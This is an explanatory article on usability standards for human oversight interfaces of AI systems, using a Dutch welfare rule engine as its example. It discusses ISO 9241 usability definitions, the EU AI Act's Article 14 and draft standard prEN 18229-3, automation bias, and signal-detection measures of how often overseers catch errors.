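# Usability standards for AI interfaces and controls in human oversight

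## Usability, human oversight and what standards do

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring it and intervening when its behaviour or output needs correcting. The person assigned to this work, the overseer, uses an interface made up of displays, alerts, approval requests, and controls for overriding or stopping the system. Usability standards give designers, buyers and testers a common way to describe how well people perform with such an interface.

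A caseworker in a Dutch welfare office is one such overseer. When a resident applies for social assistance, the software Avola applies the eligibility rules to the applicant's data and produces a report. The Leiden region describes this report in its entry *Assess assistance application* (2025) in the Algorithm Register, where Dutch authorities publicly list the algorithms they use. The report advises whether the applicant has a right to the benefit, explains how the law applies to the data, and shows which data were decisive. The caseworker makes the final decision and may depart from the advice. Avola is a rule engine, which means that it applies explicit rules people wrote from the law and does not learn from data. A caseworker who checks a trained model has the same job but less information, because a trained model has no list of rules to inspect.

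Leiden acknowledges in its entry that incorrect information about an applicant can produce incorrect advice, and that the employee may then refuse a benefit. Rotterdam, which has used Avola since June 2022, acknowledges the same risk in the Algorithm Register's *Rights of Rotterdam residents* entry. As a safeguard, Leiden says that an employee always checks the advice. How well that check works depends partly on what the employee can see and do on the screen.

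### The ISO definition of usability

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the reference definition of usability. Part 11 of its *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) defines usability as how far specified users can reach specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. ISO reviewed the standard in 2023 and confirmed it without change.

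Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users reach their goals. Suppose a caseworker handles 200 Avola reports in a month, ten of which contain wrong advice. The caseworker corrects seven of the ten, a catch rate of 70%, but also overturns four of the 190 sound reports. Seven applicants then get a wrong decision, three through missed errors and four through mistaken corrections. Following the software every time would have produced ten wrong decisions, so the caseworker's review reduced them by only 30%.

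The result of a usability test depends on which goal the tester specifies. NIST, the US standards agency, has published slides on reporting usability tests that list completion rate and number of errors as possible measures of effectiveness. If the goal is to close applications, a caseworker who approves all 200 reports unread has a completion rate of 100%. To test oversight, the tester has to make correct decisions the goal and count both the errors that the overseer caught and those the overseer missed.

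Measuring how often caseworkers catch wrong advice requires knowing how often the advice is wrong. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola's use in an unnamed Dutch city. It quotes the city's impact assessment, where the answer to a question about error metrics was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without a count of wrong advice, the city cannot tell whether its caseworkers work as a safeguard.

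Efficiency is the resources used, including time, human effort, money and materials, in relation to the results achieved. At six minutes a report, the caseworker's 200 reports take 20 hours, or about 2.9 hours for each of the seven errors corrected. If a new screen halves the reading time but the caseworker catches only four errors, the month's checking takes ten hours, or 2.5 hours per error corrected. Efficiency has improved even though three more applicants receive a wrong decision, so an efficiency figure for oversight means little without the effectiveness figure.

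The third component is satisfaction, the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations. NIST's example of a measure is the System Usability Scale, a short questionnaire. Intuitiveness, or whether a caseworker can use a control correctly without first working out how, is a separate property in ISO's definition, though people often expect it to be the third component. It affects usability through the mistakes people make and the time they lose. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of effectiveness in this kind of work, because a caseworker might well prefer the screen that lets them clear the queue fastest.

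### Why a product has no usability of its own

ISO 9241-11 defines the context of use as the combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment, where the environment includes the social and organisational surroundings. The standard treats usability as an outcome of use rather than an attribute of the product, though product features can contribute to it.

Leiden and Rotterdam can therefore run the same software with different usability. If one office has twice the caseload, or staff with half the experience, its catch rate may be lower even though the screen is the same. De Troya and colleagues describe similar pressures. A legal adviser from a civil society organisation pointed out to them that the public register stresses the caseworkers' final say but cannot show the conditions in which they exercise it. Those conditions might include time pressure and a duty to justify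 in writing every decision that departs from the advice, with quality assurance staff checking each justification. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of writing, the office has made the software's errors harder to correct.

A vendor's claim that its oversight screen "is usable" is incomplete unless it specifies the users, the goal and the conditions. For example, a test with rested volunteers and twenty cases supports a claim of usability only for those users and that workload.

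ISO 9241-11 supplies only the vocabulary for such claims. It prescribes no design process or test method, and its annex on measurement is informative, which in standards language means it imposes no requirements. So a buyer who wants a catch rate of 90% has to write that number into the specification.

For the design process there is a companion standard, Part 210 of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), or ISO 9241-210, which ISO confirmed as current in 2025. Its subject is human-centred design, an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by concentrating on how people use them and by applying knowledge from ergonomics. It organises the work into four activities:

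- understand and specify the context of use
- specify the user requirements
- produce design solutions that meet those requirements
- evaluate the designs against the requirements

For a benefits tool, the design team would begin by watching caseworkers handle their normal caseload. It might then set a requirement based on what it saw, for instance that a caseworker must be able to tell when a record about an applicant is out of date. The team would then build a prototype and give caseworkers reports containing stale records to see who notices. The standard requires users to take part throughout, and it treats repeating these activities as normal, on the grounds that nobody can specify every detail of an interaction at the start.

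Part 210 contains requirements as well as recommendations, and it has a checklist for organisations that want to claim conformance. The requirements cover how a team works and set no level of performance. According to its scope statement, Part 210 does not address health or safety in detail. If the team never writes down a requirement about catching wrong advice, the evaluation will not test for it, but the conformance paperwork can still be complete.

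### In the loop and on the loop

The phrase "a human in the loop", common in discussions of oversight, covers very different jobs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens if the person does nothing.

A person is in the loop when the process can produce no effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop when the process produces its output by default and the person can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux call the first role a gate and the second a switch. An older scale of automation levels puts the two roles one step apart. At one level the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at the next it carries out the suggestion unless a person vetoes it within a set time. Although this is only a small increase in automation on the scale, an inattentive person blocks the action at the first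 level and lets it through at the second.

The Avola caseworker is in the loop because no decision goes out without their sign-off. A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate no matter how routine it has become.

A person can be in the loop for one part of a process but not for another. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that helps to pick Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, adopts a similar rule that the system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. In both cases, staff are in the loop for the decision on each case. But if nobody approves the list before it reaches them, nobody is in the loop for choosing whom to review, and a claimant the model picks unfairly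 will already have gone through a review before a person decides anything.

Baum and Laux go further and argue that oversight in the strict sense is an on-the-loop role. On their account, an overseer is someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the process and intervene to reduce risk substantially. Clicking "approve" on every case does not make someone an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

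Taken strictly, this would seem to exclude the caseworker, which would be odd because nobody else looks at the advice before it takes effect. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, signing as part of the process and checking as its overseer. They warn that the combination is awkward, because someone who has to keep a process moving loses some of the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest adding a second overseer who reviews patterns across many cases, and designing the system to show where the person's judgement disagrees with independent benchmarks. In practice, the distinction matters when an organisation decides what to count as evidence of oversight. Signatures show only that a gate exists, so the organisation has to count corrections and compare them with the number of errors.

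The roles also need different interfaces. Someone who acts as a gate needs an approval prompt with enough information to justify a refusal. Someone who watches a system in real time needs alerts and a control that works before the output takes effect. Someone who audits a week of decisions needs searchable logs and a way to change the system's settings, since those decisions have already gone out.

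### Automation bias and use error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output or behaviour. In a hypothetical case described by De Troya and colleagues, an applicant's record is out of date, so Avola produces wrong advice. The caseworker trusts the tool because it only "implements the law" and approves the advice, so an eligible person goes without the benefit. The municipalities' wording could encourage this trust. Leiden and Rotterdam both state in the register that incorrect information is the only possible source of wrong advice, which excludes mistakes in translating the law into rules.

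A use error is an action, or a failure to act, by a user that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. ISO chose the term over "user error" to avoid implying that the user is to blame, and notes that use errors can come from a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings. The user may never learn that a use error has happened. A system malfunction does not count as a use error, so in the hypothetical case the use error is the caseworker's approval of Avola's wrong advice, not the advice itself.

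Automation bias is a tendency to trust automated advice too much, while a use error is an event, so each can occur without the other. A biased caseworker can work without error when the advice is sound, and a sceptical one can still click the wrong button. Designers need to know which problem they have, because making a button larger does not reduce misplaced trust.

### How much force a standard has

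ISO standards are voluntary, but people often read "the standard requires" as more binding than it is. Four kinds of document are relevant to an oversight interface, and they differ in the consequences of ignoring them.

| Document | Is there a duty to follow it? | What following it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | No, unless a contract or a law adds one | Evidence of recognised good practice |
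| Harmonised standard | No | A presumption of compliance with the EU law it supports, once the EU's Official Journal cites it |
| Regulator's guidance | Usually not in itself | Fewer disputes with the regulator, though a court may read the law differently |
| Law | Yes | Compliance itself; a breach can bring penalties |

The presumption of conformity makes harmonised standards attractive. A company that follows one can cite it as evidence of compliance, and an authority that doubts this has to show what is wrong. Otherwise, the company has to make the whole case for its own solution.

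A supplier does not gain a presumption of conformity just by citing a European standard number. Ireland sells its edition of ISO 9241-11, which defines usability, as I.S. EN ISO 9241-11, where "EN" marks a European standard. The sales page carries a general warning that only standards cited in the Official Journal give the presumption, and it advises buyers to check.

Contracts can also make requirements binding. ISO lists public and corporate purchasers among the intended users of Part 11, and a municipality buying a benefits tool can require human-centred design, or a minimum catch rate, in its contract with the supplier.

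The EU AI Act also covers AI used in benefit decisions. *AllotNet* cites the Act's annex of high-risk systems, which includes those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential assistance. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Why oversight needs a usable interface

Legislators could in principle require oversight and leave the interface to taste. The argument against doing so runs as follows.

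1. Oversight prevents a harm only if the overseer corrects the error before the harm occurs.
2. To do that, the overseer has to perceive a sign of the error, understand what it means, decide to intervene and carry out the intervention.
3. The overseer receives the signs and carries out the intervention through the interface.
4. The interface therefore limits every step, and a failure at any step leaves the error standing.
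5. So oversight needs an interface with which the people assigned to it can complete all the steps in the time they have.

The second premise follows Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026). *Keeping an Eye on AI*, their framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, describes oversight as a control loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Successful intervention requires a workable action and an overseer who is able to act.

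The stale record shows how an interface can limit each step. If the report doesn't date the record, the caseworker can't perceive that it is stale. If the date is in a footer among forty other fields, the caseworker may miss it. A caseworker who sees the date still has to understand that this record decided the outcome. Deciding is harder if the screen only lets the caseworker accept or reject the advice, not request fresh data. Any correction then has to go through before the refusal letter is sent.

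An overseer corrects an error only if all four steps succeed, so moderate weaknesses compound. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones have, the overseer corrects about 66% of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If one step succeeds only 30% of the time, the overseer corrects at most 30% of errors however good the other steps are, so even an excellent stop button adds little when nobody notices the fault.

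The third premise is the easiest to attack, because a caseworker can telephone the applicant or open the paper file without using the AI system's screen. This objection is fair, and it narrows the conclusion. Oversight needs some usable source of information and some usable means of control, which the AI system's own interface may or may not provide. ISO's definitions fit this narrower conclusion, since they count documentation, support and human help as parts of an interactive system. The objection is weaker where the system is fast or handles many cases; for example, a caseworker will not telephone 200 applicants a month on the chance that ten records are out of date.

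Under the ISO definition, an interface is usable to the extent that the specified users reach the specified goals with it, even if it is ugly. This is a reply to the objection that skilled people manage with bad interfaces all the time, but it makes the conclusion partly true by definition, because if usability includes effectiveness at catching errors, then catching errors requires usability. The fourth premise, that differences in design change how often real overseers succeed, is the part that could turn out false, and testing it requires experiments and accident records.

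The argument also supports effectiveness and efficiency, two of the three components of usability, more directly than it supports satisfaction. Correcting errors is a matter of effectiveness, and correcting them in time depends on efficiency. A caseworker can hate a screen and still catch every error on it, so satisfaction matters only indirectly, for example if overseers stop using a tool they dislike.

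## What the EU AI Act and its draft standard ask of an oversight interface

AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk will soon be legally required to have a usable oversight interface. *Article 14* of the AI Act requires these systems to have "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. This duty falls mainly on the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has separate duties.

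The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as assessing who is eligible for welfare benefits. Annex I lists laws on products that may contain AI, such as medical devices. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

It is unclear whether the Act covers Avola, the Dutch benefits software. The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, and a program that only applies rules people wrote arguably does not. But a list of AI system types that the EU added to the Act in 2026 includes expert and knowledge-based systems. The examples below therefore assume a trained model that advises caseworkers on the same benefit applications.

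### Article 14 clause by clause

Human oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For the benefits model, foreseeable misuse surely includes a caseworker approving everything unread, so designing only for careful caseworkers is not enough.

The oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and "context of use", a phrase that also appears in ISO's definition of usability. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider could build in an alert about unusual applications, or specify that a second caseworker in the deployer's office must review every refusal.

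Paragraph 4 then lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate".

**Understanding and monitoring.** Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. A manual can explain the limitations, but overseers need a live display to monitor the system. The designer of the benefits model might show how often caseworkers have overturned the model's advice this month, broken down by type of applicant, and flag any application unlike those in the training data. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), gives a similar example in its guide to Article 14, in which officials who use an aid-granting system should see how accurate its predictions have been and whether similar families receive similar predictions. Technicians need the same information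 in technical form, which in practice means a second screen.

**Awareness of automation bias.** Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This ability is the hardest to turn into a feature, but the requirement is the easiest to meet in a purely formal way. A banner warning that the model makes mistakes arguably meets the literal wording, because the clause requires only awareness of the bias, not success in resisting it. The word "remain" suggests, however, that one training session before launch is not enough. A designer who took the clause seriously might have caseworkers record a provisional decision before they see the model's advice, although only experiments can show whether that reduces the bias.

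**Correct interpretation.** If the model gives an application a score of 0.8, a caseworker could take this to mean that 80% of such applicants are eligible, or only that the application ranks above most others. The designer has to establish which meaning is correct and state it on the screen. AESIA recommends explanations that move from the general to the particular, in language suited to the reader. It also recommends counterfactuals, which show a rejected applicant what would have needed to be different for the application to succeed.

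**Refusing the output.** The overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Because the choice applies to the particular situation, a setting that turns the model off for the whole office isn't enough. The Act does not define the three verbs, but in ordinary English they call for different functions:

- To disregard the advice, the caseworker needs a way to complete the application without it.
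- To override it, the caseworker enters a different decision, and the software has to carry that decision through to the letter and the payment.
- To reverse it, the office has to undo something that has already taken effect, such as a refusal sent last week, so the system must have kept a record of what it changed.

**Stopping.** The overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The designer has to work out what a safe state is, which is harder than providing the button. If someone stops the benefits model halfway through a batch, the unprocessed applications should go to a caseworker's queue, and none should be refused because a deadline passed while the system was off.

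Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database, has an extra requirement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The interface would need two logins and a lock on any further action until both reviewers have confirmed. It would also be sensible to hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer just follows the first, the rate stays at one in ten. Requiring two confirmations also means losing more true matches, 19% of them if each reviewer independently rejects one in ten.

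EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. This exception is large, since AESIA gives border control as a typical use of biometric identification.

### Instructions for use, competence and authority

An overseer can only use these functions if someone has explained them. Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to supply instructions for use. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limitations under Article 13(3)(b), and AESIA treats that information as the way to give overseers the first of the five abilities. They must also describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output.

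The instructions are also the place for an interface designer to record the conditions under which the interface works. If the provider tested the benefits screen with caseworkers who handled 20 applications a day, the deployer needs to know that before it assigns its own caseworkers 60 a day.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the German engineering association VDE, deployers must also check that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. So the office needs a way to stop using the system altogether, as well as a way to reject a single piece of advice.

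An overseer's authority depends partly on software permissions. A caseworker whose job description includes the final say, but who needs a supervisor's code to enter a decision that differs from the system's, has less authority in practice than the job description states. The provider should therefore make these permissions visible and easy to set, and the deployer should check them before assigning anyone to the role.

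This duty is separate from the Act's general provision on AI literacy, which the EU weakened in 2026. Organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The change did not affect Article 26, so people assigned to oversee a high-risk system still need the necessary competence.

### When the duties apply

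The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without rewriting Articles 13, 14 or 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. According to the recitals, the delay was due to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up national authorities.

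Many existing interfaces will stay exempt for longer. If a system is already on the market on the date set for its high-risk duties under the Act, those duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The system's market date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a supplier can keep selling an unchanged product for years. If a new oversight screen counts as a significant change, the rule discourages suppliers from improving a poor one, because doing so would bring the whole system under the Act.

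The exemption is temporary for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A welfare office could therefore keep using a 2026 interface for its benefits model until then.

AI in machinery no longer falls directly under Article 14. Instead, the Commission has to write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit how far Article 14 applies where the product's own law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases, so the maker of an AI-controlled insulin pump doesn't yet know exactly which oversight rules it will have to follow.

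### The draft standard, prEN 18229-3

Article 14 does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to react or how many alerts one person can handle. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to turn the Act's requirements into technical specifications, including for human oversight. The draft standard on oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the English text as *AI trustworthiness framework* (August 2026), priced from €105.20. The free contents list shows which subjects the draft covers but not what it requires.

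The draft contains both requirements and guidance, according to the scope statement in the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from BSI, the British standards body. It is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. An annex to the draft matches its clauses to the Act. The pairings in this table are based only on the clause titles.

| Clause titles in the draft | Closest part of Article 14 | Question for the designer |
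|---|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe; technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Measures commensurate with risk and autonomy | How long does the overseer have before harm occurs? |
| Overload and conflict | Measures commensurate with risk and autonomy | What happens when alerts arrive faster than one person can handle them? |
| Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias | Awareness of over-reliance | Do overseers notice when the output is wrong? |
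| Output interpretation support; training material | Correct interpretation | What does the overseer take the output to mean? |
| Disregard; override; reverse | Refusing the output | Does the overseer's decision take effect everywhere it should? |
| Safe state transition | Stopping | What condition does the system stop in? |
| Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs; manual reviewer independence mechanisms | Two-person check | Can anyone act on a match before two people have checked it separately? |

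The clause on reaction timeframe comes under risk management, straight after one on identifying risk scenarios, which suggests that a provider would work out the available time for each kind of harm. A caseworker using the benefits model might have a day before the refusal letter goes out, but there is far less time to correct a wrong insulin dose. If the time is too short for anyone to respond, redesigning the screen won't help. The draft has a separate clause for systems in which real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

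The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. None of these titles clearly covers a caseworker who must approve each decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux would not consider this a gap, because they don't count a routine approval step as oversight in the strict sense. AESIA, by contrast, generally recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, and it advises against relying on review after the fact because harm to people's rights can be hard to reverse. If the draft's text also leaves out approval, a Spanish provider that relies on approval prompts for oversight might have to add one of the three kinds of measure to claim conformity. But the text could equally treat approval as a form of one of them.

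The draft seems to go further than the Act on automation bias, since it has a separate clause on testing for the bias, while the Act mentions only awareness of it. But the draft's whole treatment of automation bias takes up less than a page, compared with more than two pages for remote biometric identification. The testing clause's title also doesn't show whether the test has a pass mark, which matters a great deal to a provider deciding how good its interface has to be.

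Another group of clauses covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, with headings for conditions, documentation, "limitations on residual risk" and notifications. These clauses address the risk that a provider with a confusing screen could write "the deployer shall ensure careful review" in the instructions and call that an oversight measure.

### Where the draft stands

Older documents can mislead because human oversight has moved from Part 1 of the standard to Part 3. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) still listed human oversight under Part 1, together with logging and transparency. In March, the Serbian standards institute (ISS, 2026) registered a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By July, Part 1 covered only logging, as the Slovenian edition, *AI trustworthiness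 framework* (SIST, 2026), shows. The August version of Part 3 covers only human oversight. A supplier that now cites "EN 18229-1" as its oversight standard is using an outdated plan.

The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, ran in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. No result appears to be public as of early December, and Part 3 remains a draft. If the vote is positive, publication could follow quickly, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to temporarily skip the usual formal vote for AI standards that pass their enquiry, to save time. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, so a badly worded clause on overload, for example, would remain in the first edition.

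A negative vote would not necessarily mean a long delay. The draft standard on quality management for AI providers, prEN 18286, failed its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, as ETUC reported. Just under nine months later, on 19 October, the Commission announced that a reference to the finished standard had appeared in the EU's Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. At the same pace, the oversight standard would reach the Official Journal in the early summer of 2027, about five months before the first high-risk duties apply. This estimate rests on only one precedent, and five months is not long to redesign an interface and test it with users.

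Providers would gain a presumption of conformity only once the standard is cited, not when it is published. The Commission submits it for citation after reviewing whether it accurately reflects the Act. Companies and unions outside the committees have had a limited view of how the drafts develop, partly because ongoing projects are confidential. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, asked the Commission to be more open about the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

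The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. In the draft, the Commission promises further guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

### ISO/IEC 42105 and the Spanish guide

Designers who need advice before the European standard is ready can consult two other documents. The first is an international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It covers human control and monitoring throughout an AI system's life, for any type of organisation, and extends an earlier specification on controllability, ISO/IEC TS 8200. The ballot on the draft closed in February 2026. The draft seems not to have been published as a finished standard, and BSI's catalogue still listed the November 2025 version in June 2026.

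ISO/IEC 42105 is still unpublished. According to its scope statement, it will provide guidance, whereas the European draft, prEN 18229-3, also contains requirements. ISO/IEC 42105 is not a harmonised standard either. The European standards organisations can adopt international standards, but the Commission has already asked for a separate European standard on quality management because the international one did not match the Act's aims.

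AESIA's guide is free and far more concrete. It came out of Spain's pilot of a regulatory sandbox, in which companies work on compliance with the authorities' help. It covers Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, using an aid-granting system and an insulin pump as invented examples, and assigns each measure to the provider or the deployer. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA plans to revise it to reflect the 2026 amendments.

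Its most useful idea is the "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to test whether staff can notice, understand and correct the errors through the interface. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to recognise the mistake, flag it and enter the right range. In the pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to catch it and supply the correct dose.

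AESIA sensibly restricts the mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. But staff in a training session may expect errors, so a deployer should treat their catch rate there as an upper estimate of their catch rate in daily work.

The guide also recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the action the person took. An office can then count how often its caseworkers disagree with the model.

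The guide is weaker on stopping the system. It calls for a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately and a business continuity plan to restore the process afterwards, but it does not define a safe state for either example. Immediate deactivation is probably harmless for the aid system, because officials can decide applications by hand. For a patient who depends on regular insulin, switching the system off could be dangerous, and the Act's wording requires the designer to address that danger.

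### Capability or result: a test of "effectively overseen"

Suppose the benefits model's screen has everything Article 14 mentions: the decisive data, a warning about over-reliance, and working controls for overriding the advice and stopping the system. The provider then runs a trial modelled on AESIA's forced errors. Twenty trained caseworkers each work through a normal caseload containing ten wrong recommendations, and on average each caseworker catches one of the ten. Can people "effectively oversee" this system?

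A provider could argue that Article 14 requires only a capability. It requires that people *can* oversee the system and that overseers are *enabled* to interpret its output and intervene. The article sets no minimum rate at which they must catch errors. Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act has no equivalent requirement for the overseer's accuracy. The provider also doesn't hire the caseworkers or set their workload, so it would be harsh to hold it responsible for how well they perform.

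This reading makes the word "effectively" almost redundant. If having the right buttons were enough, the Act could have listed them. Article 14 also says that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Caseworkers who miss nine errors in ten do little to reduce those remaining risks. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test their systems' compliance with the part of the Act that includes Article 14, using metrics and thresholds defined in advance. It is hard to see how a provider could test compliance with Article 14 without observing people.

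The Act is better read as requiring that people be able to oversee the system when they use the interface under realistic conditions. The interface's features alone don't establish that they can, since a trial could show otherwise. On this reading, the screen in the example fails. No court has decided the point because the duty does not yet apply.

This reading does not make the provider answerable for every office's results. Suppose caseworkers in a second trial handle 20 applications a day and catch eight of the ten errors. A welfare office then assigns its staff 60 a day, and they catch four. If the provider stated in the instructions that the tested workload was 20 a day, it has a good defence, and the office has probably breached its own duties to follow the instructions and support its overseers. If the provider left workload out of the instructions, its position is much weaker, because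 Article 14 requires oversight measures to fit the context of use.

The Act still does not specify how many errors overseers must catch. "Commensurate with the risks" implies a stricter requirement for insulin doses than for a small grant, but it gives no number for either. The harmonised standard could set one, or at least require providers to set one for each system. If the standard prescribes a test for automation bias with no pass mark, a provider could run the test, record a poor catch rate and still benefit from the presumption of conformity until an authority proved that the system fell short.

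## Effectiveness: whether the overseer catches the system's errors

An effective overseer corrects the system's wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) explains that some people rely on a system too heavily and miss its errors, while others trust it too little, or themselves too much, and override outputs that were accurate or fair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, define effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks that using the system would otherwise bring.

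Two other figures are easy to mistake for effectiveness. The AI system's accuracy is the share of its outputs that are right before the overseer reviews them. Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right after review. In the earlier example of 200 benefit reports, ten of them wrong, the caseworker caught 70% of the errors, while the software's accuracy was 95% and the joint accuracy was 96.5%. A caseworker who signed every report unread would catch none of the errors, but the joint accuracy would still be 95%.

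Joint accuracy can also be lower than the system's own. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people had to tell deceptive statements from truthful ones with the help of a model that was right 90% of the time. Their final judgements were right 76% of the time, so they must have reversed at least 15% of the model's right answers, and more if they also corrected some of its wrong ones. The paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which working with AI tended to improve performance where people outperformed the system and reduce it where the system outperformed them. This is a problem for oversight because organisations often buy an AI system hoping it will outperform their staff.

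### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Testers comparing two interfaces need to separate how well people can recognise errors from how willing they are to intervene. They can do this with signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong.

The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs on which the overseer intervenes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs on which the overseer intervenes needlessly. Every output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the overseer has to draw a line somewhere and intervene on whatever falls beyond it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups. The criterion, c, is the position of the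 line. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people who check AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means the overseer is reluctant to intervene.

Suppose a welfare office tries two interfaces on 1,000 outputs, ten of which are wrong.

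| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 4% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.68 | 1.75 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | 0.88 |
| Errors caught, out of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Needless interventions, out of 990 | 198 | about 40 |

Screen A has the higher hit rate and screen B the lower false-alarm rate, but sensitivity is nearly the same, at about 1.7. Caseworkers recognise errors about equally well with either screen, and B has mainly made them less willing to intervene. The office could probably get much the same effect by keeping A and telling staff to intervene more selectively.

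Which criterion is best depends on how rare errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for this too. The overseer should intervene once the evidence is β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

β* = (share of right outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (value of leaving a right output alone + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

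With 990 right outputs and ten wrong ones, the first term (the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones) is 99. The overseer should therefore demand strong evidence before intervening, unless an error does far more harm than a needless intervention. Interface A catches three more errors than B but leads to about 158 more needless interventions, so it is the better choice only if one error does more harm than roughly 53 needless interventions. That is more plausible for a wrong insulin dose than for a wrong decision on a small grant.

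The harm done by a needless intervention depends on what the intervention does. If the caseworker only asks a colleague to take a second look, it takes some minutes of work. If the intervention replaces a right decision with a wrong one, the number of wrong decisions rises from ten to 200 with interface A, and to about 45 even with B. With errors this rare, an overseer who acts directly on every suspicion does more harm than the system would on its own. An interface should therefore let people query an output easily, as a separate step from overturning it.

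*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people who take advice from an AI system. In its model, the best criterion also depends on how accurate the person is relative to the system. A neutral attitude works best when the two are about equally accurate. Accepting more of the system's advice helps when the system is more accurate, but can do harm when the person is.

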